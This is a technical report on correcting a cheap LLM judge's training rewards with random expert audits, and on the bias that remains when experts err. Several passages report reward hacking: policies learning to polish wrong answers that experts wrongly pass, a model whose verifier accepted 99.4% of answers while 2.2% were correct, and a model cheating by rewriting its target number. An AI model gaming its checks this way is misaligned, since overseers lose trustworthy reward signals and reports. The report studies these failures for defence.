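# Fallible expert audits in debiased training rewards

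## How do expert audits correct a cheap judge's rewards?

After a language model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes outputs, each output receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, because it is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. The designer has a standard in mind, for instance that a proof be valid or that a summary cover the main points of a text. The score that an output deserves by that standard is its true reward, written t, which usually nobody observes.

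Experts could score a model's outputs, but they are slow and expensive. Many developers therefore use a second language model as a cheap judge, which gives every output a score f. The judge makes systematic errors. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, list three biases found in earlier work: judges tend to favour longer answers, answers from models similar to themselves, and whichever answer comes first in a comparison. Such errors do not average out as the data grow, and a policy trained on f will learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

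A compromise is to let the judge score everything and have experts check a small random sample. Each check is an expert audit, the expert's score is the expert label y, and the chance that an output goes to an expert is the audit probability p. The developer can use the audits to measure the judge's error and then subtract it. This helps more than pooling the expert labels with the judge's scores. If experts score 5% of the outputs and the judge scores the other 95%, the pool keeps 95% of the judge's bias.

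### The debiased reward

The correction fits in one line:

reward = f + (A/p)(y − f)

A is 1 if an expert audited the output and 0 if not. The first term is the judge's score, which every output has. The bracket is the difference between the expert's score and the judge's, which exists only for audited outputs. Dividing by p scales that difference up, so each audited output also represents the unaudited ones.

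Suppose p = 0.05, so that an expert audits one output in twenty on average. The judge gives a wrong answer 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an expert would give it 0. If the answer is not audited, A is 0, the second term disappears, and the policy receives 0.9, which is far too high. If it is audited, the reward is 0.9 + 20 × (0 − 0.9) = −17.1, which is far below the bottom of the scale. These cases have probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, so the average reward is 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 17.1 = 0, the expert's score. The same holds for any f and y, because A/p averages 1, so the two f's cancel and y remains. Statisticians call such a reward unbiased for y.

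*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces the division by p to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952, and the version that adds a prediction such as f to Cassel and co-authors in 1976.

For a single output, the random choice of whether to audit gives the debiased reward a variance of (y − f)²(1 − p)/p, which is zero when the judge agrees with the expert. In the example, the variance is about 15.4, or a standard deviation of 3.9 on a scale one unit wide. A poor judge therefore makes the reward noisier without making it wrong on average.

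The audit probability p can also vary between outputs, as long as the developer knows it. The least noisy plan sets p in proportion to the typical size (root mean square) of the judge's error on that kind of output, so audits go mostly where the judge is likely to be wrong. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* adopts this plan from earlier work on choosing which data to label.

### Why the judge may be wrong

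Estimators of this form are doubly robust, a property that Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, trace to research on missing data and causal inference. To estimate the effect of a treatment, a researcher fits one model that predicts which patients receive it and another that predicts patients' outcomes from their features. The doubly robust estimate combines the two models, and with enough data it converges to the right answer if either is correct. In the audit setting, the expert label is the missing data point, the audit probability corresponds to the treatment model, and the judge corresponds to the outcome model.

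A little algebra shows why one of the two is enough. Suppose the developer divides by q while the real audit probability is p. The average reward is then f + (p/q)(y − f), which misses y by

(p/q − 1)(y − f).

The error left after correction is the judge's error multiplied by 1 − p/q, so it is zero if either q equals p or the judge agrees with the expert. For an average over many outputs, the judge need only match the expert's expected label on each kind of output. If the system is meant to audit 5% of outputs but a queueing fault lets only 4% through, p/q is 0.8 and the correction removes four fifths of the judge's error. The wrong answer above then earns 0.18 on average instead of 0.

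In most applications both models are guesses, but in an audit scheme the developer runs the lottery and so knows p. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same formula to evaluating AI agents. It recommends random human audits over a panel of three automated judges whenever there is money for human labels, because the audits' validity follows from "a design the evaluator controls". It also adds a condition that is easy to break in practice. A developer who also uses expert labels to recalibrate the judge must keep each output's own label out of the fit that produces its f. Otherwise f depends partly on y, and the cancellation fails.

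### From averages to gradients

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the same correction for scientists who have many machine predictions and few careful measurements. In the terms of this subject, let experts label n outputs and let the judge alone score another N, with N much larger. The estimate of the average expert label is

(average of f over the N outputs) − (average of f − y over the n outputs).

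The second average, called the rectifier, estimates how much the judge overscores. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) describes the method as the special case in which every item has the same chance of being labeled.

An invented example shows what the judge contributes. Experts check 500 outputs and the judge scores 10,000 more, passing 80% of them. Among the 500, the judge passes 14% that the expert fails and fails 2% that the expert passes, so it overshoots by 12 points and the corrected pass rate is 68%. The 95% interval that Angelopoulos and colleagues derive is

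estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − y)/n + variance of f/N),

which here gives 3.4 points either way. The 500 expert labels alone would give 4.1. That is a real gain and a modest one, because this judge is mediocre and nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the rectifier.

A worse judge brings no gain. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, point out that the variance depends on y − f, and can exceed the variance of y if y and f are only weakly correlated. The usual remedy multiplies f by a weight λ wherever it appears, which turns the debiased reward into λf + (A/p)(y − λf) and keeps its average at y. But λ has to be estimated from the same scarce expert labels. Mani and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed data and plentiful judge scores, the weighted estimate beats n expert labels alone only if the correlation between judge and expert exceeds 1/√(n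 − 2). With 50 labels the threshold is about 0.14, which most usable judges should clear. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) fits a separate weight for each pair of models under comparison, since a judge may be reliable on one pair and useless on another. In its simulations the average weight approaches one for a perfect judge and zero for an uninformative one.

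Training uses a gradient, the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises the average reward fastest. The simplest policy-gradient methods estimate it by computing the direction that makes each sampled output more probable, multiplying that direction by the output's reward, and averaging over outputs. Because the reward is only a multiplier, the debiased reward gives, on average, the same gradient as expert labels on every output would. Angelopoulos and colleagues had already defined their rectifier for gradients in general, as the expected difference between the gradient with real labels and the gradient with predicted labels. They used it to build confidence intervals rather than for training.

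This argument does not hold for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that samples several outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Because the division is not linear, the average of the result is no longer what the expert labels would give. A single reward of −17.1 inflates its group's standard deviation and shrinks every other signal in the group. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns against forming a mixed reward and normalising it once. It has the trusted source and the judge score the same outputs, normalises each set of scores separately, and combines the resulting gradients.

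### Debiased DPO

Xia and colleagues apply the correction to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that does without reward scores. Its data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a label for the better one, and its loss is low when the policy has shifted probability toward the better response relative to a frozen starting model. Their debiased loss starts from the average loss over N pairs with the judge's labels. From it they subtract an estimate of the bias:

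(1/n) × sum over the n expert-labelled pairs of w × (loss with the judge's label − loss with the expert's label).

This is the same rectifier with a weight w added. Expert labels often come from an existing dataset whose responses another model wrote, and the judge's errors on those responses may not resemble its errors on the new ones. The weight is the product of two density ratios, one for each response in the pair. Each ratio is the response's probability under the model that wrote the new data divided by its probability under the model that wrote the expert-labelled data. Pairs that the new model is more likely to produce than the other model count for more.

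The main theorem bounds how much true reward the trained policy loses compared with the ideal policy, with a term for each source of error. The term from the judge-labelled data shrinks as 1/√N. The term from the expert labels shrinks as √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which judge and expert disagree, so if they disagree on one pair in ten, each expert label counts as ten in that term. The last term comes from errors in w and disappears if both datasets come from the same known model.

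Xia and colleagues took pairs with reliable labels, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a bad judge, and then restored the correct label on a random 20% of the pairs. They compared their method with plain DPO on the same mixture and with DPO on only reliable labels. For the sentiment task, they trained the very small gpt-neo-125m to write positive film reviews. For the other tasks, they used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. In a further dialogue experiment, a weak model, Qwen3-1.7B, supplied the judge's labels and a much larger model supplied labels in place of the human. Their labels matched on 62% of pairs. The win rates below are against the starting model for sentiment and against the datasets' reference responses for the other tasks. Sampling was nearly deterministic for summaries and dialogue.

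| Task and source of bad labels | Plain DPO | Debiased DPO | DPO with reliable labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, random flips | 83.92% | 93.30% | 96.14% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.00% | 78.82% | 80.37% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.30% | 67.05% | 68.02% |
| Dialogue, weak model as judge | 72.26% | 79.08% | 83.70% |

With random flips, the correction closes between 77% and 92% of the gap between plain DPO and reliable labels. With a real weak judge it closes 60%, although the disagreement rate is about the same (38% against 40%). One experiment isn't enough to establish why, but a real judge's mistakes cluster on certain kinds of response, unlike random flips, so the real-judge result in the last row is probably the better guide to practice. The reliable labels are not all human; those for sentiment came from gpt-4o-mini.

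### ABC-Align and the cost of staying unbiased

Frankel and colleagues start from the complaint that unbiased corrections are too noisy when expert labels are scarce, and they propose to accept some bias in exchange. At each training step their method computes three gradients. Let G be the average gradient over the n audited outputs with expert labels, G′ the average over those same outputs with the judge's labels, and H the average over N unaudited outputs, again with the judge's labels. The update is

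aG + bH + (1 − a − b)G′.

Most known methods are particular choices of a and b. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 trains on expert labels alone, while a = 0 and b = 1 trains on the judge alone. With equal audit probabilities, the debiased reward has a = 1 and b = N/(N + n), the share of outputs that no expert saw. PP-SSL, a 2025 method and the main point of comparison, keeps a = 1 and tunes b during training.

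The weight a on the expert gradient alone decides the bias. If B is the difference between the gradient the judge's labels would give on average and the one expert labels would give, the bias of the update is (1 − a)B. The expected squared error is

(1 − a)²B² + [(1 − a − b)²τ² + a²σ² + 2a(1 − a − b)C]/n + b²τ²/N.

Here σ² and τ² are the variances of a single output's gradient under expert and judge labels, and C is the covariance between the two gradients. The first term is squared bias, the second is noise from the small audited batch, and the last is noise from the large unaudited batch.

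Fixing a = 1 removes the first term. The rest is at least S/n for any b and N, where S = σ² − C²/τ² is the part of the variation in the expert gradient that the judge's gradient does not predict. More judge scores cannot lower this bound, because only the n audits carry information about the judge's mistakes. If the two gradients have a correlation of 0.8, S is 36% of σ², so using the judge is equivalent to having at most a little under three times as many expert labels. Frankel and colleagues also cite a proof by Dorner and co-authors (2025) that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no unbiased scheme can save more than half of the expert labels. This limit applies to developers who want to use audits to supervise a model stronger than the judge.

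With N very large, the best weight on the expert gradient is a = B²/(B² + S/n), and the squared error is a × S/n. If S/n is 0.02 and B² is 0.005, the best a is 0.2, and the error falls from 0.02 to 0.004. As the judge gets worse, a rises toward 1 and the method approaches the unbiased one. Nobody knows B or S in advance, so the algorithm has to estimate them or tune a and b during training. For GRPO, it splits the audited batch in two and compares the judge's apparent error in the two halves, which keeps sampling noise from being counted as bias.

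In the reward-model experiment, Frankel and colleagues trained the scoring layer of the open model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection. With human labels on 1% of the pairs and a simulated judge that flipped the labels on 20% of the rest, ABC-Align picked the preferred response in 77% of held-out pairs, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for human labels alone. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B by GRPO on grade-school mathematics, where an automatic answer check replaced the expert. ABC-Align's accuracy on new problems was 72.1% with trusted scores on 5% of prompts and 75.2% with trusted scores on 30%, and PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 points lower.

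Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that random flips are again an easy kind of judge error to correct, so they repeated the reward-model test with real smaller models as judges, at 5% human labels. With a judge that agreed with humans on 82% of pairs, ABC-Align reached 76%, against 72% for PP-SSL and 66% for human labels alone. With a judge that had random weights and agreed with humans half the time, ABC-Align still reached 71%. Such a judge carries no information about preferences, so part of the advantage presumably comes from reducing noise in the gradient.

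A developer who fears the judge's bias more than noise has reason to keep a = 1. Noise can cancel over many training steps, whereas the bias (1 − a)B pushes the policy in the direction of the judge's errors for as long as a stays below 1. (Frankel and colleagues describe a variant in which this term fades with time.)

### What the correction assumes

The debiased reward averages to the true reward under four conditions.

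- Chance alone decides which outputs go to an expert. If reviewers may skip the ones they find hard, the audited outputs no longer represent the others, and the measured error of the judge is off by the difference.
- The developer knows p for every output, and p is never zero. A type of output that experts never see keeps the judge's error in full.
- The audited outputs come from the current policy. Training changes what the policy writes, and old audits measure the judge's error on outputs that may have become rare. Frankel and colleagues assume fresh samples at every step. Density-ratio weights like those of Xia and colleagues can adapt older audits, provided the older policy gave the new outputs a fair chance of appearing.
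- The expert label equals the true reward. Angelopoulos and colleagues use "labeled" and "gold-standard" interchangeably, and both training methods likewise measure the judge's bias against labels that they take to be correct.

Careful engineering can secure the first three assumptions. Random sampling does not help with the last, because the formula averages to y even where y differs from t. An expert's mistake then enters the reward as if it were a correction. The following sections examine that assumption.

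## What error remains when the expert's label is wrong?

An expert may misread a proof, apply the wrong standard, or pass a fluent answer without checking it. The expert error y − t is the difference between the label and the true reward. The debiased reward splits exactly into three parts:

reward = t + (y − t) + (A/p − 1)(y − f).

The last part is noise from the audit lottery, which averages zero for every output. Writing E[ ] for an average over outputs and lotteries, this leaves

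E[reward] = E[t] + E[y − t] = E[y].

The bias relative to the truth is therefore E[y − t], the average expert error. The judge's score and the audit probability appear only in the part that cancels, so neither a better judge nor more audits can reduce this bias.

Published proofs usually cover only the expert's label y, not the truth t. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, review a version of the correction that social scientists use and say its biggest requirement is gold-standard labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, let the human label represent "the latent truth". *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests its method by deliberately corrupting the judges, for instance by making them all fail together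 on about 8% of the items. Its intervals stay valid, but they cover the average human label. The step from y to t, the running example, and the formulas below with no named source are original to this report.

### A running example

Suppose that 60% of a policy's answers are correct and that the cheap judge passes 78% of them. The expert has a sensitivity of 0.95, which means that 95% of correct answers pass, and a specificity of 0.80, which means that 80% of wrong answers fail. Chen and colleagues give the standard formula for the pass rate of an imperfect judge, and it works equally well for an imperfect expert:

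pass rate = sensitivity × share correct + (1 − specificity) × share wrong
= 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.65.

The corrected estimate centres on 65%, which is 5 points too high because the expert wrongly passes 8% of all answers and wrongly fails only 3%. The correction is still well worth making, since the judge's estimate alone was 18 points too high.

Suppose the judge scores 10,000 answers, the expert audits a separate random sample, and the two disagree on 25% of the audited answers. The variance of f is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172, and the variance of f − y is 0.25 − 0.13² = 0.233. With these values, the interval formula of Angelopoulos and colleagues gives the widths below. The last two columns compare the results with the true 60%.

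| Audits | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains 60% | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% ± 9.5 points | 82% | 7.0 points |
| 500 | 65% ± 4.3 points | 38% | 5.5 points |
| 5,000 | 65% ± 1.6 points | about 1 in 100,000 | 5.1 points |

With few audits, the interval is wide enough to include the truth most of the time, more or less by luck. Going from 500 audits to 5,000 takes ten times as much expert work but reduces the typical error by less than half a point. The extra audits mostly narrow the interval around the wrong number.

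Improving the judge does not help either. A judge that reproduced all the expert's verdicts would give an estimate of 65% ± 0.9 points. A judge that was always right would pass 60% of the answers and disagree with the expert on 11%. The correction would count those disagreements as the judge's mistakes and raise the estimate from the correct 60% to 65%.

Changing the estimator does not remove the error either. Chen and colleagues compare the debiased estimate with Rogan and Gladen's 1978 method, which measures the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the human-labelled sample, then solves the pass-rate formula for the share correct. If the human labels come from the expert in this example, that method also converges to 65%. Reweighting the judge's scores by λ still leaves the estimate centred on 65%.

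### Why the audits give no warning

A policy that is right 65% of the time, audited by a perfect expert, can produce judge scores and expert labels with the same distribution as the policy and expert in the example. No statistical test on those scores and labels can distinguish the two cases.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a policy that learns from a fixed pass/fail verifier (an automatic check such as a set of unit tests) and a monitor that sees the full record of the training run, including the prompts, outputs, verdicts and gradients. Correctness affects the run only through the verdicts, so the record would look the same whether every accepted output was correct or some were wrong. They prove that the monitor's detection rate for accepted errors therefore equals its false-alarm rate. They also prove that, for any accepted output, some assignment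 of right and wrong consistent with the record makes the monitor mislabel that output with a probability of at least one half. Finally, they show that no controller using only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers.

Moya and colleagues escape these limits with audits, which they define as revealing the true label. If a fallible expert does the auditing, the first argument applies to the expert as it did to the verifier, because the truth affects the record only through the labels the expert gives. Moya and colleagues note that their limits hold only for methods without outside knowledge of the task. A developer who can run the code, or who knows that a certain theorem is false, can rule out some of the expert's verdicts, but the debiased reward does not use such knowledge.

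### Three kinds of expert error

An estimate of the pass rate can be right even when many labels are wrong. If the expert's specificity were 0.925 instead of 0.80, false acceptances and false rejections would each make up 3% of the answers, and the estimate would centre on the true rate of 60%. In training, however, it matters which outputs get the wrong labels.

Let s be the direction that makes a sampled output more probable, so that the policy gradient is the average of reward × s. Substituting the split from above gives

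E[reward × s] = E[t × s] + E[(y − t) × s].

The first term is the gradient the designer wants, and the second is what the expert's errors add. For each prompt, s averages to zero over the policy's outputs, because their probabilities sum to 1 and some must fall if others rise. An error that is the same for every output to a prompt therefore adds nothing to the gradient. For example, an expert who marks everything 0.1 too high biases the average score by 0.1 but does no harm in training.

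The mildest errors would average out if the expert scored the same output many times. For example, a teacher might grade an essay 0.6 one day and 0.8 the next when it deserves 0.7. With such errors, the second term is zero and only the variance grows. If the expert's scores have a variance of v around the truth, the reward's variance rises by v/p. At p = 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.1 in the expert's scores contributes a standard deviation of 0.45 to the reward.

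Mistakes in pass/fail labels can't average to zero among correct outputs or among wrong ones, because a mistake can only lower a correct output's label from 1 to 0 or raise a wrong output's label from 0 to 1. Egami and Shin make the same point about categorical labels in general. They call the errors "inherently nonclassical", meaning that they don't fit the usual model of random noise around the true value.

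#### Errors that depend only on correctness

For pass/fail labels, the most benign case is an expert whose chance of a mistake depends only on whether the output is correct. A wrong output then has an expected label of 1 − specificity and a correct one has an expected label equal to the sensitivity. Both fit the formula

expected label = (1 − specificity) + J × t, with J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

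The constant drops out of the gradient, so the expert's labels give J times the true gradient. In the running example J is 0.75, so the policy moves in the right direction, but the gradient is three quarters of its true size. An expert with J = 0 passes correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, and the policy learns nothing from the labels. If J is negative, training makes the policy worse.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automated verifiers, gives the same factor for verifiers and calls it Youden's index. Gupta and Joshi point out that the factor is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the group's mean reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which introduces a further factor.

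If the gradient is weaker but the noise stays the same, the policy needs about 1/J² = 1.8 times as many samples to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio. Many algorithms also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting model. When the reward signal is scaled down to three quarters, a fixed penalty weighs a third more relative to the reward, so the final policy can differ from the one that accurate labels would have produced, even after very long training.

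J also distorts the measured progress of a training run. In the example, the corrected pass rate is 0.20 + 0.75 × the true share of correct answers. A policy that improves from 20% to 95% correct will appear to improve from 35% to 91%, so the bias goes from 15 points too high to about 4 points too low. A developer who knew the bias at the start of training therefore could not correct for it by subtracting the same amount throughout the run.

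The expert may be more accurate on some prompts than on others. Suppose J is 0.9 in algebra and 0.3 in geometry. The gradient gives algebra three times as much weight as geometry for the same true improvement, so training may neglect geometry. But within each prompt, training still favours correct answers over wrong ones and doesn't favour one wrong answer over another.

#### Errors that depend on something else

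The third kind of error depends on other features of the output, such as its length, its tone, or whether it cites a source. For example, the expert's sensitivity could stay at 0.95 and specificity at 0.80 while the false acceptances cluster among polished answers. If a quarter of the wrong answers are polished, and the expert passes 65% of those but only 5% of the plain ones, the average over wrong answers is still 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.20. The overall pass rate is still 65%, and if the expert disagrees with the judge as often as before, the interval is also unchanged.

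With an average reward of 0.65, plain wrong answers now fall 0.60 below the average, while polished wrong answers are exactly at the average, so the gradient doesn't discourage them. If the errors were evenly spread, every wrong answer would be 0.45 below the average.

The effect is clearest on a prompt so hard that every answer the policy can produce is wrong, which makes the true gradient zero. Evenly spread errors also give a zero gradient, because every answer has the same expected label, 0.20. With clustered errors, a polished answer has an expected label of 0.65 and a plain one 0.05, so the policy learns to polish its answers. The second term, E[(y − t) × s], adds this new direction to the gradient. Gupta and Joshi make the same distinction for verifiers. They call an error random if, given the true reward, it is independent of the prompt and the output. They call it systematic if it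 depends on a property of the output, and a policy can learn to trigger only systematic errors.

Moya and colleagues give a formula for the pull of such errors. If the scorer gives every accepted output a reward of 1, the gradient points along

(1 − q) × (direction toward correct answers) + q × (direction toward accepted errors),

where q is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. For the expert in the running example q is 8/65, or 12%. The errors' share of accepted outputs rises if the sum of two terms is positive. The first is proportional to q, so errors that are already common attract more of the update. The second is positive when the direction that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours errors over correct answers, and negative when it does the opposite. In their simplest case, the policy chooses among one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer,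 with a separate parameter for each. The error then gains on the correct answer exactly when it is already the more probable of the two.

They also trained a small open model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After training by GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Their own correction, using accurate audits of a quarter of the accepted answers, raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%. If a hurried auditor had also read only the last two digits, the auditor's label y would have equalled the verifier's score f on every answer, and the debiased reward would have been the same as the verifier's reward.

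### What one wrong label does at an audit rate of 5%

Dividing by p magnifies the expert's mistakes as much as the judge's. If an expert gives an audited output the label y when it deserves t, its reward changes by (y − t)/p, whatever score the judge gave. On a pass/fail scale with p = 0.05, one wrong verdict moves the reward by 20. If the expert passes a wrong answer that the judge failed, the reward is 20 instead of 0. If the judge also passed it, the reward is 1 instead of −19.

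On average this adds nothing to the bias already derived, because the expert sees such an answer only one time in twenty. But the error comes in rare, very large jumps. When p varies between outputs, the jumps are largest where audits are rarest. An audit plan might set p = 0.01 for outputs on which the judge seems reliable, and an expert error on one of them would then shift that output's reward by 100.

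In GRPO, a single jump in one answer's reward also changes the signal for the other answers to the same prompt. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when one of K rewards in a group is extremely low, that answer's normalised score approaches −(K − 1)/√K and every other answer's score approaches +1/√K. With eight answers, these are about −2.5 and +0.35. So if an expert fails a correct answer that the judge had passed, GRPO sharply lowers that answer's probability and raises the probability of all the others, including the wrong ones. For a false acceptance the signs reverse, and the other answers in the group lose probability, including the correct ones.

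Li and colleagues also found that large corrections can do damage even when the labels are right. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, on arithmetic puzzles with a test that it could cheat by rewriting the target number in its own solution file. A reliable check audited about 28% of the answers that passed this test, and each cheat it caught received a reward of 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94. They did not divide by the standard deviation, so that the correction would be unbiased. The correction almost stopped the cheating, but the models' solve rate on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of models trained with a biased scheme on the same audit budget. The biased scheme checked whole groups of answers, starting with the groups in which the fewest had passed.

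That experiment isolates the harm from noise, since the check made no mistakes to amplify. Li and colleagues say in their limitations that a strong verifier with blind spots would push the policy toward those blind spots. Clustered expert errors are such blind spots, and the jumps they cause do not cancel over a long run.

### When the expert is worse than the judge

Frankel and colleagues measure the judge's bias B against the expert's labels, so by their account an update that gives the expert gradient its full weight, a = 1, is unbiased. Measured against the truth, the expected update is a × (gradient from expert labels) + (1 − a) × (gradient from the judge's labels), and subtracting the true gradient gives

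bias = a × (expert bias) + (1 − a) × (judge bias).

At a = 1 the judge's bias disappears and the expert's remains in full. Whether that is a good exchange depends on which of the two is larger. The same formula holds for blended pass rates, where the numbers are easier to follow:

| Judge bias | Expert bias | Error at a = 0 | Error at a = 0.5 | Error at a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +18 points | +5 points | +18 | +11.5 | +5 |
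| +2 points | +5 points | +2 | +3.5 | +5 |
| −5 points | +5 points | −5 | 0 | +5 |

The first row is the running example, where full correction is the best choice between 0 and 1. In the second row the expert is worse than the judge, and full correction more than doubles the error. An expert could plausibly be worse where the work is tedious rather than deep, for example if the judge can run a program and the expert has ten minutes to read it. In the third row the biases have opposite signs, and an equal blend cancels them.

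Gradients have many dimensions, so the two biases are unlikely to cancel exactly, but a blend can still reduce the bias. If the two biases are equally large and at right angles, equal weights leave a bias 71% as large as either one. Frankel and colleagues designed their method to reduce noise, so this is a separate advantage.

Nobody can find the right a from expert labels. The method of Frankel and colleagues estimates B from audited outputs. If the judge is perfect and the expert is biased, B is the expert's bias with its sign reversed, and the algorithm attributes all of it to the judge.

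In the earlier example of that method, B² was 0.005 and the noise floor S/n was 0.02, which gave a = 0.2 and a squared error of 0.004 measured against the expert. If the judge is perfect, the squared error against the truth is a² × (B² + S/n), which is 0.001. If the developer then pays for ten times as many audits, S/n falls to 0.002 and a = B²/(B² + S/n) rises to 0.71. The squared error against the expert drops to about 0.0014, but the squared error against the truth rises to about 0.0036, more than three times its earlier value.

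If the developer then compared the two policies on a new test set labelled by the same expert, the policy with the larger a would tend to look better.

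## Does random expert error average out during training?

If an expert's mistakes depend only on whether an output is correct, the average gradient keeps its direction and shrinks by the factor J. The algebra alone is not enough to determine how much the mistakes harm a real training run, because the run has a limited number of steps and its algorithm normalises rewards and clips (caps) large updates. In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured this harm by training models on deliberately corrupted rewards or on the verdicts of imperfect verifiers, and reached conclusions that look incompatible at first.

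### What the sign of J decides

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether a verifier's errors only slow learning down or also change where it ends. They model GRPO as a repeated choice among a few kinds of answer to one prompt, some correct and some wrong, and follow its average behaviour. If m is the probability of a wrong answer, then

dm/dt = −η × (J/σ) × m²(1 − m)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Apart from J, every factor after the minus sign is positive as long as m lies strictly between 0 and 1. If J is positive, however small, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over.

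In this model, training reaches the same final accuracy for every positive J, but at different speeds. For the expert in the running example, the formula gives a training speed that is 77% of the speed with accurate labels when 40% of answers are wrong, 58% when 5% are wrong, and 32% when 1% are wrong. As the policy improves, accurate rewards become nearly uniform, so dividing by their small standard deviation σ magnifies the remaining signal. False rejections keep σ from shrinking, so the signal is magnified less and the last few wrong answers take much longer to remove.

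Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python code. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, but the final scores differed. According to the survey by Gupta and Joshi, training at J = 0.3 ended at 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and at 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. The proof that all positive values of J lead to the same outcome also omits the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the policy settles at a mixture of correct and wrong answers that depends on J.

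### Random flips

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the open model Qwen3 8B by GRPO on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, a weighted coin toss decided whether to invert every test result for all 16 programs the model wrote. The trained models were then scored on 90 other problems, with no test results inverted.

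| Chance of inverting a group | Best validation score | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | – |
| 10% | 0.894 | −0.6 (−2.6 to +1.4) |
| 20% | 0.896 | −0.4 (−2.0 to +1.2) |
| 30% | 0.880 | −2.1 (−3.7 to −0.4) |
| 40% | 0.817 | −8.3 (−13.7 to −3.0) |
| 50% | 0.599 | −30.1 (−48.1 to −12.2) |

Each row averages four to six runs. At 50% noise, the test results carry no information on average, yet the score is above the untrained model's 0.487. The noise didn't affect a separate penalty for answers without a code block, so the model could at least learn the format.

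Inverting a whole group does relatively little harm. At a rate of 10%, nine updates in ten are right and one is exactly backwards, which leaves 80% of the clean update on average. An expert who misjudges single outputs instead scrambles the ranking within a group. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of individual programs at the same 10% rate, Qwen3 8B's best score fell by 3.6 points. It fell by 4.6 points when they inverted individual test results, and by about 1 point when they inverted whole groups. GLM4 9B also lost more from individual errors than from whole-group inversion. J is 0.8 in all of these settings, so J alone doesn't determine how much the score falls, though most of the settings had only one or two runs.

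They also varied the two error rates separately, from 5% to 50% each, in a grid of 25 settings. The best scores ranged from 0.906 down to 0.781, the latter when both rates were 50%. The score was 0.878 with 50% false acceptances and 5% false rejections, and 0.896 with the rates swapped. This gap is most likely variation between single runs. The experiment could not show whether false acceptances do more harm, because it applied errors to a whole group of programs at once. One random draw decided whether every pass in the group became a fail, and another decided whether every fail became a pass. If exactly one of these changes happened, all programs got the same reward and the model learned nothing about correctness from the group. If both happened, the ranking reversed. Swapping the two error rates does not change the probability of either outcome.

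Gupta and Joshi cite this study when they advise prioritizing precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Plesner and colleagues say their grid does not establish that precision should take priority. The comparison at J = 0.3 is better evidence that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections, although the difference was only 1.4 points.

### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied training with errors in the answer key. They started from a set of mathematics problems whose correct answers earlier researchers had replaced with wrong ones generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on this key had seemed to work almost as well as training on a correct one. Zhu and Kang rechecked the key with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection. They removed 16.4% of the problems because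 their supposedly wrong answers were right, which left 12,769.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by GRPO on the cleaned-up wrong key. Compared with training on a correct key, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, a standard benchmark, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on competition problems. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box worked about as well as training on the wrong key. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

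Zhu and Kang also studied errors made by humans, using BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries. They checked 600 of its training examples by hand and found errors in 372. They trained five models, of 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and on the corrected ones. On a test set that others had corrected independently, models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points less accurate.

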